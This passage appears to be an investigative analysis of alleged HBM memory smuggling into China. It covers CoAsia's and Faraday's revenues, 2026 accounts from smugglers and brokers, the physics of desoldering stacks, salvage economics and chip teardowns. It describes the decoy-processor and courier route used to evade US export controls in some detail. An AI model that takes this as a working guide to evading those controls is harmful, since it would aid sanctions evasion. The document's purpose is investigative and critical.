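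The description was accurate for CoAsia, whose revenue in the second quarter of 2025 was almost the same as in late 2024 and in the third quarter was 20% below the year before. Faraday's revenue took longer to fall. In the second quarter it was still 70% higher than a year earlier, and the company's gross margin of 24% suggests that it was still delivering goods with a large bought-in component. The monthly filings for July and August, which were available by September, may have looked closer to normal, since revenue for the third quarter as a whole was only 12% higher than a year earlier. But Faraday's margin did not recover fully until the last quarter. If its surge did consist of Samsung memory, Faraday was probably still shipping packages for months after CoAsia's sales had dropped.

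SemiAnalysis's claim to have ended the sales is hard to check. CoAsia's unusual sales averaged about NT$2.6 billion a month in the first quarter. If they had continued at that rate until the article appeared in mid-April, they would have added about NT$1.3 billion to second-quarter revenue. CoAsia's other business would then have earned only about NT$5.5 billion, a fifth less than in late 2024. That is possible, since the company's total revenue in the third quarter was no higher than that, so the quarterly figures cannot show whether the sales ended before or after the article. The private warning or the article could have ended them, but so could the stricter checks on packaged chips that BIS announced in January, a decision by Samsung to cut off supply, or the completion of a single large order. CoAsia's monthly revenues for January to April would help narrow down the cause. A collapse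 in February would make the warning or the new rule more likely, while high sales until the end of March would make both less likely.

A return to normal revenue is also weak evidence about the wider trade. If a buyer turns to another distributor or design firm, the first supplier's revenue falls just as it would if the buyer had given up. In February 2026, according to TechRadar, AI Frontiers still regarded the problem of packaged HBM as apparently contained. Nine months later, The Information described a smuggler who had his own chip design firm, used packaging houses in several countries, and dealt in newer memory from both Samsung and SK Hynix. None of this had to pass through CoAsia or Faraday. SemiAnalysis may well have been right that one channel closed, but the method had not died out.

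The revenue method worked in 2025 because CoAsia and Faraday are listed in Taiwan and small enough for one order to stand out. It could miss an order placed with a private design firm, which need not publish monthly sales, or with a large listed company, which could absorb an order of the same size without a visible change in revenue. Smugglers who read the April article had reason to choose either kind of partner.

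### Revenue during the 2026 price boom

By early 2026, memory prices were rising so sharply that revenue growth was nearly useless as a sign of diversion. Nanya's revenue in April 2026 was NT$25.5 billion, about eight times what it was a year earlier, according to Borecraft. Digital Today reported that revenue at Supreme Electronics, Samsung's largest memory distributor in Taiwan, rose 137% in the first quarter of 2026 from a year earlier, and that its March revenue was NT$53.3 billion.

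CoAsia's revenue also rose, to NT$10.2 billion in the first quarter of 2026. This was 30% more than in the previous quarter, a smaller rise than the 2025 jump and modest next to Supreme's growth. The fairest comparison is with the first quarter of 2024, before the controls and the surge. CoAsia's revenue grew by 39% over those two years, and higher prices could account for all of that growth.

A full-size repeat of the 2025 episode is unlikely. Another NT$7.7 billion of unusual sales would have made up three quarters of CoAsia's revenue for the quarter, leaving its ordinary business at barely a third of its former size during a boom. A flow of a few hundred million NT dollars could easily go unnoticed in the total. Faraday's revenue for the same quarter was NT$2.59 billion, almost unchanged from two years earlier, which leaves little room for a second surge.

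Investigators can correct for prices by comparing a suspect distributor's revenue with that of others that sell the same maker's products. The comparison works only when the suspect's revenue clearly differs from that of its peers, as CoAsia's appears to have done in early 2025, when the market was weak.

### SemiAnalysis's interests

Both of SemiAnalysis's articles on the scheme are partly paywalled and use charts from data products the firm sells. A scoop about banned memory attracts subscribers. But the firm's customers pay for numbers they can rely on, and a false accusation against two listed companies would harm the firm.

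SemiAnalysis also campaigns openly for stricter controls. Patel and colleagues write that "by no means should HBM be allowed to be shipped into China", ask the US government to blacklist CXMT, and urge intelligence agencies to look for further HBM smuggling. On ChinaTalk, Patel called the Trump administration's actions against China weak so far and offered to advise it. These aims give SemiAnalysis a reason to present an ambiguous trade as a loophole. Its announcement that the trade had stopped made that case somewhat less urgent, but also let it claim a success.

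The December 2024 controls cover HBM2E, but the September article describes them as covering "anything more advanced than HBM2E". Had HBM2E been exempt, CoAsia could have shipped it to China as loose stacks, without Faraday, SPIL or a decoy processor. The allegation is consistent with the actual controls, but the error is a reason to consider SemiAnalysis more reliable on the chip trade than on the law. It doesn't affect the revenue figures, which the companies published themselves.

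### Records that could identify the buyer

Revenue totals show when the unusual sales happened to within a quarter, or to within a month where there are monthly filings, and they set an upper limit on the value of those sales. Other records would be needed to establish who bought the goods, what the buyer did with them and whether anyone took the packages apart.

Taiwan's accounting standards follow the international ones, which require a company to disclose its revenue from each customer that provides at least 10% of the total, although it may withhold the customer's name. CoAsia's revenue for 2025 was NT$34.7 billion. If Faraday took most of the extra memory, it should appear in CoAsia's annual accounts as a customer worth more than NT$3.5 billion, probably under a code. Faraday's accounts should also show a large new customer for that year. If either entry is missing, that would seriously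 weaken the allegation. Finding both would support the first half of the route, from CoAsia through Faraday to a single buyer. An investigator would still need Faraday's contract, the design of the 16-nanometre die and the shipping papers to establish what that buyer wanted.

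## Accounts from smugglers, brokers and buyers in 2026

On 2 November 2026, The Information published an investigation that drew on interviews with people who said they took part in the trade. They described the purpose of the packages, their route into mainland China and the demand for the memory. CoAsia's and Faraday's revenues had already shown that unusual goods probably passed through both companies in early 2025, but not why buyers wanted them.

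Several outlets summarised the investigation within two days. *Huawei tells some clients to source their own HBM, report says* (Stan, 2026), on the technology site The Next Web, describes the route in detail. *“韓 HBM 없으면 中 AI칩 못 만든다”…밀수업자들 기상천외한 수법까지* (서, 2026), in the South Korean newspaper Herald Business, quotes the dealers at greater length. *"삼성·SK HBM, 중국서 4000달러에 거래"…미국 수출통제 뚫은 밀수 시장* (한, 2026), in another Korean newspaper, Financial News, repeats much of the same information. All three articles depend on The Information's reporting. Where they agree, they probably describe the investigation correctly, but their agreement is not further evidence that the investigation is right. Stan notes that The Next Web did not verify the investigation.

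### The people interviewed

According to Stan, The Information spoke to smugglers, Huawei customers and other people familiar with Huawei's supply chain. The central figure, a smuggler who owns a chip design firm, explained the method himself, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI chip smugglers exploit trade control loophole to bring banned HBM*. TechRadar, citing the technology site Wccftech, describes him as a man in his forties who is fluent in Chinese and Korean and has a background in the Korean chip industry. He would know firsthand what memory he ordered, which packaging houses he hired and how he declared the goods. He might know much less about the workshops in China or which accelerators the memory ended up in.

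A Shenzhen broker in their twenties, who deals in the memory after it arrives, told The Information that one unit of HBM3E sold for about $4,000, up from several hundred dollars a year earlier. A broker sees prices and buyers directly but may know the route only from hearsay. The broker rejected the label of smuggler and spoke of contributing to the motherland.

서 also quotes a smuggler who orders memory from South Korea and plans to sell most of his stake in his company next year. He probably owns the design firm, although 서 does not say so. If he does, he may be The Information's main source on how the packages are made and exported.

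Huawei's customers can report what Huawei told them and whether they had to look for memory themselves, but they may not know where a dealer obtained it. "Familiar with the supply chain" is looser and could describe an engineer who handled Korean stacks or someone who heard about them from a colleague. 서 mentions no interview with a packaging house, courier or workshop technician, so the description of their work may come from the dealers.

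### From the design firm to the workshop

The design firm's processors are too weak for any data centre to buy. On paper, however, the firm is an ordinary chip designer, and according to TechRadar, the processors give it a reason to order advanced HBM in volume. The smuggler can later export the memory as part of these decoy processors.

The least explained part of the account is how he gets the memory. Because HBM is so scarce, a small firm with no successful product would normally struggle to get an allocation of HBM3E. The maker's engineers might also expect to discuss the processor that would use it. Buying through a distributor could explain how the firm got the memory, since the maker might then know little about the final customer, but 서 and Stan don't describe one.

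Packaging houses in Taiwan, South Korea and Southeast Asia join the Korean memory to the processors. The choice of country affects which records exist. If a Korean house does the work, the memory leaves South Korea as part of a processor, so there may be no Korean export declaration for loose HBM. If a house in Taiwan does it, the memory is first exported as loose stacks, and that shipment needs a US licence if the exporter knows the memory is for a Chinese company. A memory maker deceived by the design firm could claim it didn't know about the Chinese buyer, but the firm's owner could not.

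The finished packages go to Hong Kong under the export code for processors, according to Stan. Couriers and commuters then carry them into mainland China in luggage and car boots. TechRadar gives the same route, while 서 does not mention Hong Kong.

The stop in Hong Kong offers no obvious advantage under US law. BIS has treated Hong Kong as part of China since the end of 2020, so a package that could lawfully go there could normally also go to the same buyer in Shenzhen. If the smuggler fully trusted the co-packaged exclusion, he could use ordinary freight for the whole journey. Carrying the goods by hand suggests that he or his buyers wanted to avoid something at the mainland border, possibly Chinese import tax, which is unrelated to US controls, or a customs record naming the mainland buyer.

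Couriers could plausibly carry the decoy packages by hand because each is only a few centimetres across. If each package held six stacks, as an Nvidia Hopper does, a hundred of them would contain enough memory for 75 accelerators with eight stacks each. Supplying half a million such accelerators would take more than 6,000 loads of that size. Couriers could therefore easily support a profitable business, but supplying a large part of Huawei's production would require a much bigger operation.

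On the mainland, workshops heat the packages until the solder softens, lift off the memory and discard the processors. Stan reports that many stacks crack or warp. 서 and 한 say the main buyers of the surviving memory are Huawei's customers.

The owner's description of his business weakens the argument that the exports are lawful. According to TechRadar, it is hard to argue that processing is a package's dominant function, as the co-packaged exclusion requires, when nearly all of the package's value lies in its memory. If the processor works, a defence lawyer could still point that out. But a prosecutor who obtained the same description under oath would have direct evidence that the firm designed the processor to obtain and export memory. No such evidence of the seller's purpose is public for the Faraday packages.

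### What Huawei reportedly told its customers

People familiar with Huawei's supply chain told The Information that Huawei had told some customers what memory its next flagship AI chip, the Ascend 960DT, would use. Summaries of the report differ on how much of that memory would be Korean. Stan writes that the chip will run "largely" on Samsung and SK Hynix memory. 서 and 한 use Korean phrases that mean a considerable share, which need not be a majority. On that reading, Huawei could still plan to use Chinese memory in many of the chips.

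The 960DT's specifications help explain why Huawei would want Korean memory. Huawei told customers that the chip would perform twice as well as its existing product. 森焱 (2026) reports in *華為自研 HBM 登 ISSCC 2027 昇騰 960DT 標稱頻寬高於 B300* that the chip's stated memory bandwidth is higher than the 8 TB/s of Nvidia's B300. Huawei would need at least seven stacks of HBM3E, at 1.2 TB/s each, to exceed that figure. It would need at least ten stacks of HBM3, the generation closest in performance to CXMT's current product, or eighteen of Samsung's fastest HBM2E. The stockpile is largely HBM2E, so it is of little use for this chip.

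Huawei is also designing its own memory. It will present a paper on a custom HBM design in San Francisco on 16 February 2027, according to *華為將發表客製化 HBM 論文 數據接腳是 HBM4 標準兩倍* (森焱, 2026). The research design uses five layers and hybrid bonding, which joins wafers directly without solder bumps. Huawei has set no date for mass production. According to *先進製程受阻改攻封裝 華為混合鍵合HBM論文引南韓警惕* (DIGITIMES, 2026), Huawei appears to be turning to advanced packaging because US controls have blocked its progress in advanced chip manufacturing.

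This work does not contradict the reported plan to use Korean memory, but the two kinds of memory need different processor interfaces. Huawei's design has 4,096 data lines, four times as many as HBM3E, so a 960DT built only for that design could not use standard Korean parts. If The Information's sources are right, at least one version of the chip must accept standard stacks. A detailed specification could confirm this before anyone takes a finished chip apart.

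Huawei also asked some customers to find HBM themselves because it could no longer buy the memory directly from the Korean makers. These customers would presumably buy the stacks and hand them over for packaging with Huawei's logic dies. They would then bear the cost and much of the legal risk, and Huawei's purchasing records might show no foreign memory.

The request would explain why smugglers reportedly sell mainly to Huawei's customers and not to Huawei. Dealers and customers are on opposite sides of the trade, so their agreement on this point would be the best corroboration within the investigation. But the published summaries do not identify who named the main buyers, so the same people may have described both the request and the buyers.

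The request is also better evidence than the statement about the 960DT. Huawei has a commercial reason to promise Korean memory, since customers are likely to trust it more than CXMT's. A customer can also repeat that promise accurately without knowing whether Huawei has secured any supply. But Huawei has little to gain from admitting that it cannot obtain a component. If the customers reported the request correctly, the shortage was serious, whatever memory the 960DT eventually contains.

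서 and 한 mention DeepSeek and Moonshot as Chinese AI developers that need powerful processors with HBM, but neither writer accuses the companies of buying smuggled memory.

### The memory makers' replies

Stan reports that Samsung and SK Hynix told The Information they comply with export rules. According to 서, SK Hynix said it strictly follows US and South Korean export controls and has not supplied Huawei since the US restrictions of 2020. 서 reports no reply from Huawei or from either government.

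These replies are compatible with the smugglers' account, in which the memory makers sell to a design firm or distributor outside China and might not know what happened to the stacks. Finding SK Hynix memory inside a Huawei chip would therefore not prove that SK Hynix had sold to Huawei since the restrictions. It would be more useful to know how the two companies check small HBM customers, for example whether they ask who buys the finished processors.

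The Information pointed out that the makers could still come under US scrutiny if their memory appears in Chinese AI chips. Something similar happened to TSMC in 2024, when the US government investigated the company after a chip it had made turned up in a Huawei product, and later ordered it to stop exporting AI chips to China. After the November report, a supplier will also find it harder to plead ignorance if an obscure design firm orders HBM3E for a processor with no apparent market.

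### Comparison with the 2025 allegation

SemiAnalysis's account of CoAsia and Faraday and The Information's investigation describe the same basic method, but most of the details differ.

| | 2025 allegation | 2026 account |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | Samsung HBM2E | Samsung and SK Hynix memory, including HBM3E |
| Firm that ordered the memory | Faraday, through CoAsia | Unnamed design firm owned by a smuggler |
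| Processor | Cheap 16 nm logic die, later described as non-functional | Server processor too weak for any data centre |
| Packaging | SPIL in Taiwan | Unnamed houses in Taiwan, South Korea and Southeast Asia |
| Route | Taiwan to China | Hong Kong, then by hand to the mainland |
| Buyers in China | Unnamed companies, with Huawei as the reported end user | Mainly Huawei's customers |
| Published basis | Company revenues and unnamed sources | Anonymous dealers, customers and supply-chain sources |

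The newer memory makes the 2026 account more serious, because HBM3E suits the accelerators Huawei plans to build next and the stockpile contains mostly older stacks. Using packaging companies in several countries would also make the trade harder to stop, because a smuggler who lost access to one in Taiwan could turn to one elsewhere.

The two reports are only partly independent. The Information's sources described their own dealings and gave details that do not appear in SemiAnalysis's earlier article, including the Hong Kong route and the couriers, so they could not have copied these from it. But SemiAnalysis had published the central idea a year and a half before, and a dealer could have read about it and started a real business, or simply repeated it to a reporter. The reports' agreement on the weak processor and the removal of the memory in China is therefore weaker evidence than it would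 be if nobody had published those details before.

The 2026 testimony is also limited evidence about Faraday. If workshops do recover usable HBM3E, Faraday's president was probably wrong to claim that desoldering cannot recover HBM. That would remove one objection to the 2025 allegation, but it would not show that Faraday's customers ever removed any memory. Even if The Information's account is entirely accurate, it does not establish that CoAsia's unusual sales were connected to decoys.

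SemiAnalysis named companies, so anyone could check its claims against their revenues, and Faraday could deny the charge. The Information named no design firm, packaging house or distributor, which protected its sources but left outsiders with almost nothing to check.

### The reliability of the testimony

The smuggler admitted to conduct that could lead to prosecution, and people seldom invent such admissions. Anonymity lowers his risk, though, so the admission carries less weight. His plan to leave the business may also explain why he was willing to talk. Seo quotes him as worried that rivals now use his route, that more dealers make detection easier, and that South Korean and US enforcement will tighten. Someone trying to impress a reporter or attract customers would be unlikely to invent these worries.

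The broker has a clearer motive to exaggerate than the Huawei customers, because a high price quoted in a well-known publication can help a dealer in the next negotiation. The customers may have wanted to explain delays in their own projects, but nothing in the summaries suggests they misreported Huawei's request.

The claim that the method is spreading depends heavily on the smuggler's remark about his rivals. He could have met them at packaging houses or heard about them from workshops, but he would have no reliable way to count them. The Information itself said the extent of the smuggling was unclear.

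TechRadar criticised the report for relying heavily on anonymous dealers and giving no shipment volumes, seizures, company names or failure rates. Without volumes, nobody can tell whether the route supplies a few hundred accelerators or many thousands. With a company name, investigators could compare the firm's memory orders with its processor sales, and with a seized package, they could test whether the processor worked. Reporters often have to leave out such details to protect their sources, but readers must then rely on the publication's judgement of who was telling the truth.

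The testimony makes it likely that at least one firm sent Korean HBM to China with decoy processors in 2026, but it is too limited to establish how many firms do so or how much memory Huawei's customers receive. The smugglers can make money only if enough stacks survive the heat and still work in another package. The testimony gives no failure rate, so it is hard to judge whether the trade is profitable or the account credible.

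## Physical evidence on removing and reusing memory

The smugglers' business depends on technicians being able to take an HBM stack out of a finished package and make it work in another. Nobody appears to have published a test of whether this can be done. The available evidence comes from how packaging houses attach memory, a laboratory that extracts stacks to study them, and secondhand accounts of the workshops in Shenzhen.

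### How a package holds its memory

Large solder balls attach an accelerator's package to its circuit board, smaller bumps attach the interposer to the base of the package, and the smallest joints, called microbumps, attach the memory stacks and the logic die to the interposer. A repairer can replace the whole package by melting only the large balls, but removing the memory requires separating the microbumps.

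Each memory stack rests on thousands of joints, only 36 micrometres apart. Without support, joints this small would soon crack, because silicon and the materials beneath it expand by different amounts when the chip warms up. Packaging companies therefore fill the gaps with underfill, a liquid resin that hardens and spreads the strain. They usually also surround the stacks and the logic die with a moulding compound to keep the assembly stiff.

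The underfill is a hardened resin that, unlike solder, does not melt when reheated. It can still hold a stack down after the microbumps have melted, and the silicon may break before the resin gives way. This is the best physical argument for Faraday's claim that nobody can recover HBM by desoldering.

Manufacturers have also had little reason to make removal easy, because the normal process doesn't require anyone to take a memory stack off. SemiAnalysis' *Packaging Developments from ECTC* describes CoWoS, the TSMC process used for Nvidia's AI chips, as a "chip last" technology. The factory prepares the wiring first and adds the expensive dies late, so that a fault in the wiring is less likely to waste them.

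### What removal can damage

한 reports that heating a package too quickly, or keeping it hot for too long, can bend or crack the stack. Silicon, copper, solder and resin expand at different rates, so rapid heating strains the boundaries between them, and the thin DRAM dies can bend or separate. The dies inside a stack are usually joined by their own microbumps, which TechPowerUp, citing the market researcher TrendForce, describes as more widely used than hybrid bonding. Heat that frees the stack from the interposer therefore also reaches these microbumps, which have to stay intact.

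Too much heat can cause damage that isn't visible. DRAM stores data as electrical charges, and overheating can leave some cells unable to hold their charge as long as they should. A stack with this fault might pass a quick check and then produce errors in service.

Even an undamaged stack has uneven solder and bits of resin on its underside after removal. To work again, it needs thousands of clean contacts at almost exactly the same height. The HBM standard includes a few spare data lines that can replace broken ones, but they can't make up for a patch of torn contacts.

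Newer stacks are probably harder to recover. SemiAnalysis' *Scaling the Memory Wall* describes higher layer counts as a common trend in accelerator memory. A twelve-die HBM3E stack is about as tall as an eight-die one, so its dies have to be thinner, and it has more internal joints that can fail. Removing memory intact would therefore be harder for the 2026 smugglers who deal in HBM3E than for anyone removing the eight-die HBM2E described in the 2025 allegation.

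TechInsights' *High Bandwidth Memory in NVIDIA HGX B300* examines a twelve-die Micron HBM3E stack that analysts extracted from one of Nvidia's newest accelerators. They X-rayed the stack, cut it into cross-sections and removed its layers one by one, which destroyed it. A laboratory planning this kind of analysis does not need usable contacts or working memory cells, and can sacrifice everything around the stack to get it out. The analysis is good evidence that a stack can be removed from a modern accelerator in recognisable condition, but it does not show whether the memory would still have worked.

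### Faraday's claim and the workshop accounts

Faraday's president, Steve Wang, told the Taipei Times, "It is impossible to recover an HBM unit through desoldering." Taken literally, his claim covers every kind of package, so a single working stack recovered this way would disprove it. TechRadar points out that the sources for The Information's 2026 investigation describe workshops doing what Wang called impossible.

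All the accounts of the workshops mention losses. TechRadar reports high failure rates, citing the Korean newspaper Seoul Economic Daily, and HardverFokusz.hu's *Kína trükkös módszerrel kerüli meg a HBM-tilalmat* (2026), a Hungarian summary, also mentions a high failure rate. Neither gives a number, and both appear to rely on the same testimony as Stan's report of cracked and warped stacks.

The admission of heavy losses makes that testimony more believable. An engineer would expect such losses from the way a package is built, and a dealer promoting the memory would have little reason to mention breakage. However, anyone who knows about chip packaging could list the same risks without having seen a workshop.

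The market offers some indirect evidence that removal works. A Shenzhen broker quoted about $4,000 for a stack of HBM3E, and buyers would soon stop paying that if the stacks never worked. But some of the memory on sale may never have been in a package. Darth Sahara (2026), in *The Information раскрыло схему контрабанды запрещённых HBM-микросхем в Китай*, reports that brokers also sell surplus stock from manufacturers whose projects were cancelled or cut back. Those stacks would be new, so their sale would not show that removal works.

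Wang's claim is probably wrong as a general statement. Nothing known about the construction of HBM rules out recovery, and people who say they trade in recovered stacks describe recovery as routine but wasteful. He may have meant something narrower, such as that nobody could recover stacks reliably enough to make money. That was more plausible in 2025, when even HBM3E sold for only several hundred dollars in China. He may also have been right about Faraday's own packages, since no outsider is known to have examined one.

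A laboratory could test whether memory stacks can generally be reused by removing them from working packages, mounting them in new ones and running them under load for several weeks. It would need a fairly large sample, because if six out of ten stacks survived, the true survival rate could still be anywhere from about 30% to 85%. A trial with 30 stacks would use $120,000 worth of memory at the Shenzhen price, a small expense for a government that wants to know whether its export controls can be evaded this way. The result would apply to packages built in the normal way, so testing Wang's claim about Faraday's products would require some of those products.

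### Packages built to come apart

SemiAnalysis believes that Faraday's packages were built to come apart easily. This is an inference, because the passage reproduced in SemiWiki's *Hei, where did you learn that trick Faraday?* mentions deliberately weak joints but no examination of a package.

Underfill and moulding help the memory in a real accelerator run at full speed through years of heating and cooling. A decoy package only has to survive the journey to China, so its designer can leave out much of that reinforcement. If the processor never has to use the memory, the electrical connections can also be poor or missing. Wang's statement could therefore be false of a decoy even if it is nearly true of an Nvidia H200. Likewise, a workshop that can recover memory from decoys might not be able to recover it from an H200.

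If the smugglers had their packages designed to come apart, it is odd that the losses reported in 2026 include so many cracked or warped stacks. The packaging houses may have used their standard process. The smuggler in The Information's investigation poses as an ordinary chip designer, and asking for weak joints might have exposed him. Alternatively, HBM3E may be so fragile that it often breaks even when removed from a weak package, or the workshops may be clumsy.

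Examining a seized package would help decide between these explanations and could also indicate how much the packaging house knew. Normal reinforcement of the memory would be consistent with the house believing it was assembling a genuine product. If the memory was barely attached, the house's engineers must have noticed that the package could not last in a server.

### Testing and matching recovered stacks

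A workshop can see a cracked stack, but other faults are hard to find before the memory is in a new package. Memory makers test finished stacks with specialised equipment that connects to test circuits in the base die. A workshop without this equipment may have to sell stacks it has checked only by eye, and the buyer then discovers a faulty one only after joining it to an expensive logic die and several other stacks.

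If 1% of stacks have a hidden fault, all eight stacks will work in 92% of eight-stack accelerators. That share falls to 66% at a 5% fault rate and 43% at 10%. A buyer who can't test the memory should therefore pay much less for a recovered stack than for a new one, unless the seller agrees to replace failures. If the $4,000 price applies to recovered stacks, either someone is testing them well or buyers are desperate enough to accept the risk of faults.

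Packaging causes further losses even when all the parts are good. TechPowerUp reported that about 25% of Huawei's Ascend 910B and 910C units failed when the compute dies were joined to the memory, though Huawei may have improved on this since. If half of 100 removed stacks survive and a quarter of the new accelerators then fail, only about 37 stacks end up in working products. Adding a 5% rate of hidden faults reduces the number to about 25.

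HardverFokusz.hu connects the workshops' business to the poor yields at CXMT, where only 20% to 30% of the HBM3E is usable. The low yield matters mainly because it leaves buyers with few alternatives. A workshop that saved half of its stacks would have a higher success rate than CXMT, but its failures would destroy finished memory that someone had already bought and smuggled, whereas CXMT can replace the silicon it loses.

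A recovered stack must also be compatible with the chip that will use it. HBM2E and HBM3 have the same number of data lines, but they group them differently and run at different voltages, so a processor designed only for HBM2E can't use HBM3. HBM3E extends HBM3, and a chip designed for one may accept the other if its designers allowed for it. Later generations will be harder to match. Ahmad, DC and colleagues (2026) note in *EMIB-T Roadmap, Custom HBM, HBM4 Packaging Challenges, Microfluidic Cooling, Photonic Interconnects* that HBM4E doubles the number of input and output connections.

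The logic die and all the stacks normally share one flat cooling surface, so a stack that sits too low or at a slight angle cools badly. Accelerators spread data evenly across their stacks, so the slowest stack can limit the speed of the others. A manufacturer would therefore want eight stacks of the same capacity and speed. It would also prefer them to come from the same maker, because it normally has to adjust and test its chip for each maker's memory.

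Decoys have a clear advantage over salvage because a smuggler can order hundreds of identical new stacks, while a workshop that dismantles old accelerators gets whatever its suppliers bring in.

The A100, which Nvidia launched in 2020, is probably the old Nvidia accelerator that best matches a current Huawei one. It has up to 80 GB of HBM2E and 2 TB/s of bandwidth, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese firms turn to used Nvidia GPUs following Beijing H20 crackdown*. That works out to 16 GB and 400 GB/s for each of its five stacks, the same as in the Ascend 910C. If half the stacks survived, Huawei would need the memory from more than three A100s to fill the eight places in each 910C. It is unknown whether the 910C's processor would accept those stacks.

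Memory from an A100 would be of little use for the planned Ascend 960DT, whose stated bandwidth requires HBM3E. The H200 uses HBM3E, but it is a much newer and more valuable chip.

### Reports of salvage from accelerators

There is very little public evidence that anyone in China salvages HBM from real accelerators. The most direct report is a single sentence by Darth Sahara, who writes that brokers sell chips extracted from old Nvidia accelerators. He attributes this to The Information but cites the news site The Decoder as his source, so the claim is at least thirdhand. He gives no quantity, model or price. He also writes "chips" rather than "memory", although the context is a trade in HBM and his headline also calls HBM "chips".

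Other reports show that Chinese workshops are skilled at taking Nvidia products apart. BNN Bloomberg's *In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms* (2025), a Reuters story, describes around a dozen small companies that repair A100s, H100s and other accelerators, including one that handles up to 500 a month. The services include diagnosing and repairing memory faults. This would be important evidence if it involved replacing individual HBM stacks, but the story doesn't describe how the companies repair the memory, and some faults need only a software change or work on the circuit board.

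GamersNexus' *THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET* (2025) describes independent repair shops that take valuable components from dead graphics boards and build cards with more memory than Nvidia's own versions. One man told its reporters that removing a GPU and giving it new solder balls was not difficult. The work takes skill, but it involves the large solder joints under a complete package.

The conversion of gaming cards is also poor evidence that HBM can be removed and reused. Khan, in *A Huge Inventory Of GeForce RTX 5090 Is Getting Turned Into AI*, reports that a Chinese company moves the processor and memory chips from RTX 5090 cards to new boards designed for AI servers. The RTX 5090 uses GDDR, graphics memory that sits around the processor in separate chips. Each chip has a protective casing and relatively large contacts, and is made to be soldered to an ordinary circuit board. An HBM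 stack has neither the casing nor the large contacts.

The word "stripped" is also confusing. Tom's Hardware, citing DIGITIMES, describes firms that strip A100s and H100s and turn them into cheap systems for running AI models. The firms want the accelerators for their computing power and existing software. There is no suggestion that they separate the memory from the processor, which would make the accelerators unusable for this work.

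| Report | Hardware taken apart | HBM removed from its package? | Value as evidence of HBM salvage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darth Sahara | Old Nvidia accelerators | Probably | Weak: one thirdhand sentence |
| BNN Bloomberg | Faulty A100s and H100s | Not stated | Weak: shows relevant skills and a supply of faulty boards |
| Tom's Hardware | Used A100s and H100s | No sign of it | None |
| GamersNexus | Dead graphics boards | No sign of it | None |
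| Khan | RTX 5090 gaming cards | No, they use GDDR | None |
| TechInsights | Nvidia B300 | Yes, for study | Good for removal, none for reuse |

### When salvage would pay

An H200 has six stacks of HBM3E. At $4,000 each, they are worth $24,000 if all survive and $12,000 if half do. Stripping the accelerator makes sense only if the surviving stacks are worth more than the owner could get for the intact accelerator plus the cost of removal and testing. The break-even survival rate is that sum divided by the full value of the memory. Selling the leftover parts lowers this rate a little.

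Server prices in China from July 2025 give a rough idea of what intact accelerators are worth. According to BNN Bloomberg, industry sources expected a server with eight H20s, the weaker chip Nvidia made for China, to cost more than 1 million yuan ($139,400). That is at least $17,400 per accelerator, including its share of the rest of the server. A server with eight B200s, a newer and much faster chip, cost more than 3 million yuan, or more than $52,000 per accelerator.

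The H200 should be worth more than the H20. Both are Nvidia Hopper chips, but the H200 has the computing power of the H100, which Tom's Hardware puts at roughly three to seven times that of the H20 for AI work. If an H200 were worth only as much as an H20, its owner would need 73% of the memory stacks to survive removal to break even on stripping it. At any price above $24,000, stripping it would lose money even if every stack survived.

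The table excludes the cost of removing and testing the memory. For an H20 or H200, every $2,400 of that cost raises the required rate by ten percentage points. The table also assumes that the H20 has six stacks that sell at the HBM3E price. This makes salvage look more profitable than it is, because the original H20 uses HBM3, the same generation as the six stacks that TechInsights found in another Hopper chip.

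| Accelerator | Value if not stripped | Memory at $4,000 a stack | Survival rate needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working B200, eight stacks | about $52,000 | $32,000 | Over 100% |
| Working H200, six stacks | More than an H20 | $24,000 | Over 73% |
| Working H20, six stacks | about $17,400 | $24,000 | 73% |
| Faulty H20 that can be repaired | $14,600–16,000 | $24,000 | 61–67% |
| H200 beyond repair | Close to zero | $24,000 | Enough to cover the work |

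The value of the faulty H20 is the price of a working one minus the $1,400 to $2,800 that one repair company charged per accelerator. A faulty board would sell for less than this, because the buyer takes the risk that the repair fails. If a board sold for $8,000, the survival rate would need to be only a third.

The prices for the accelerators and the memory also date from more than a year apart. In 2025, with HBM3E at perhaps $500 a stack, the six stacks in an H200 would have sold for $3,000, and nobody would have dismantled a working accelerator for that. The price of memory has since risen about eightfold. If the price of an H20 has risen by more than 38% over the same period, stripping a working one can't be profitable at any survival rate. But H20s may have become cheaper, because Chinese regulators effectively banned purchases of them in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. An owner who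 could no longer sell H20s to large companies might accept a price low enough to interest a workshop.

The phrase "high failure rates" suggests that well under 73% of stacks survive, and the decoy packages in those accounts may be easier to take apart than a real accelerator. If half the stacks survive, stripping a working H20 at its 2025 price would be profitable only if the price of HBM3E reached about $5,800. For a B200, it would have to reach about $13,000. Working accelerators are therefore an unlikely source of memory at current prices.

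If removing and testing the memory from an H200 that is beyond repair cost as much as the most expensive repair, $2,800, a workshop would need to save only 12% of that memory, less than one stack, to break even. But few H200s or B200s are likely to be beyond repair yet, because both models are recent and Nvidia's accelerators generally last two to five years before they need repair, according to industry sources cited by Reuters. Most of the broken accelerators in China are probably A100s and H100s, whose older memory should sell for less than $4,000 a stack. Some of them failed because of their memory, and the rest have often run around the clock for years.

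The number of dead boards also limits the trade. If each of the roughly twelve repair companies received 500 accelerators a month, as many as the largest one described, and found one in ten beyond repair, there would be 600 dead boards a month. At five stacks each, those boards would contain 3,000 stacks. If half survived removal, there would be enough for about 190 accelerators a month at eight stacks each, or about 2,250 a year. By comparison, Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026.

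## Teardowns of Chinese AI chips

Diverted memory is useful only once it works inside a Chinese accelerator, which a laboratory can buy and take apart. A teardown identifies the memory's maker far more reliably than a dealer's account or a revenue chart, but it reveals much less about how the memory reached China. In 2025 a laboratory found Korean memory in Huawei's Ascend 910C, but Chinese firms had legally bought large quantities of that type before the controls.

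### What a laboratory can identify

Analysts start with the steps that do the least damage, because the later ones destroy the chip.

| Step | What it can identify | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs and surface marks | Part name, maker, sometimes a date code | Someone may have altered or removed the marks |
| X-ray | Position of the dies, hidden joints | Reveals little about who made the dies |
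| Cross-section under an electron microscope | Number of dies, spacing of the joints, solder and resin | Destroys the stack |
| Removal of the layers one by one | Maker, capacity of each die, manufacturing process | Needs a known die for comparison |

Photographs alone can give a misleading count of a chip's memory stacks. According to Tom's Hardware, Huawei's original Ascend 910 has four stacks of HBM2E and two dummy dies that keep the package uniform. Someone looking at a photograph could mistake the dummy dies for memory and count six stacks.

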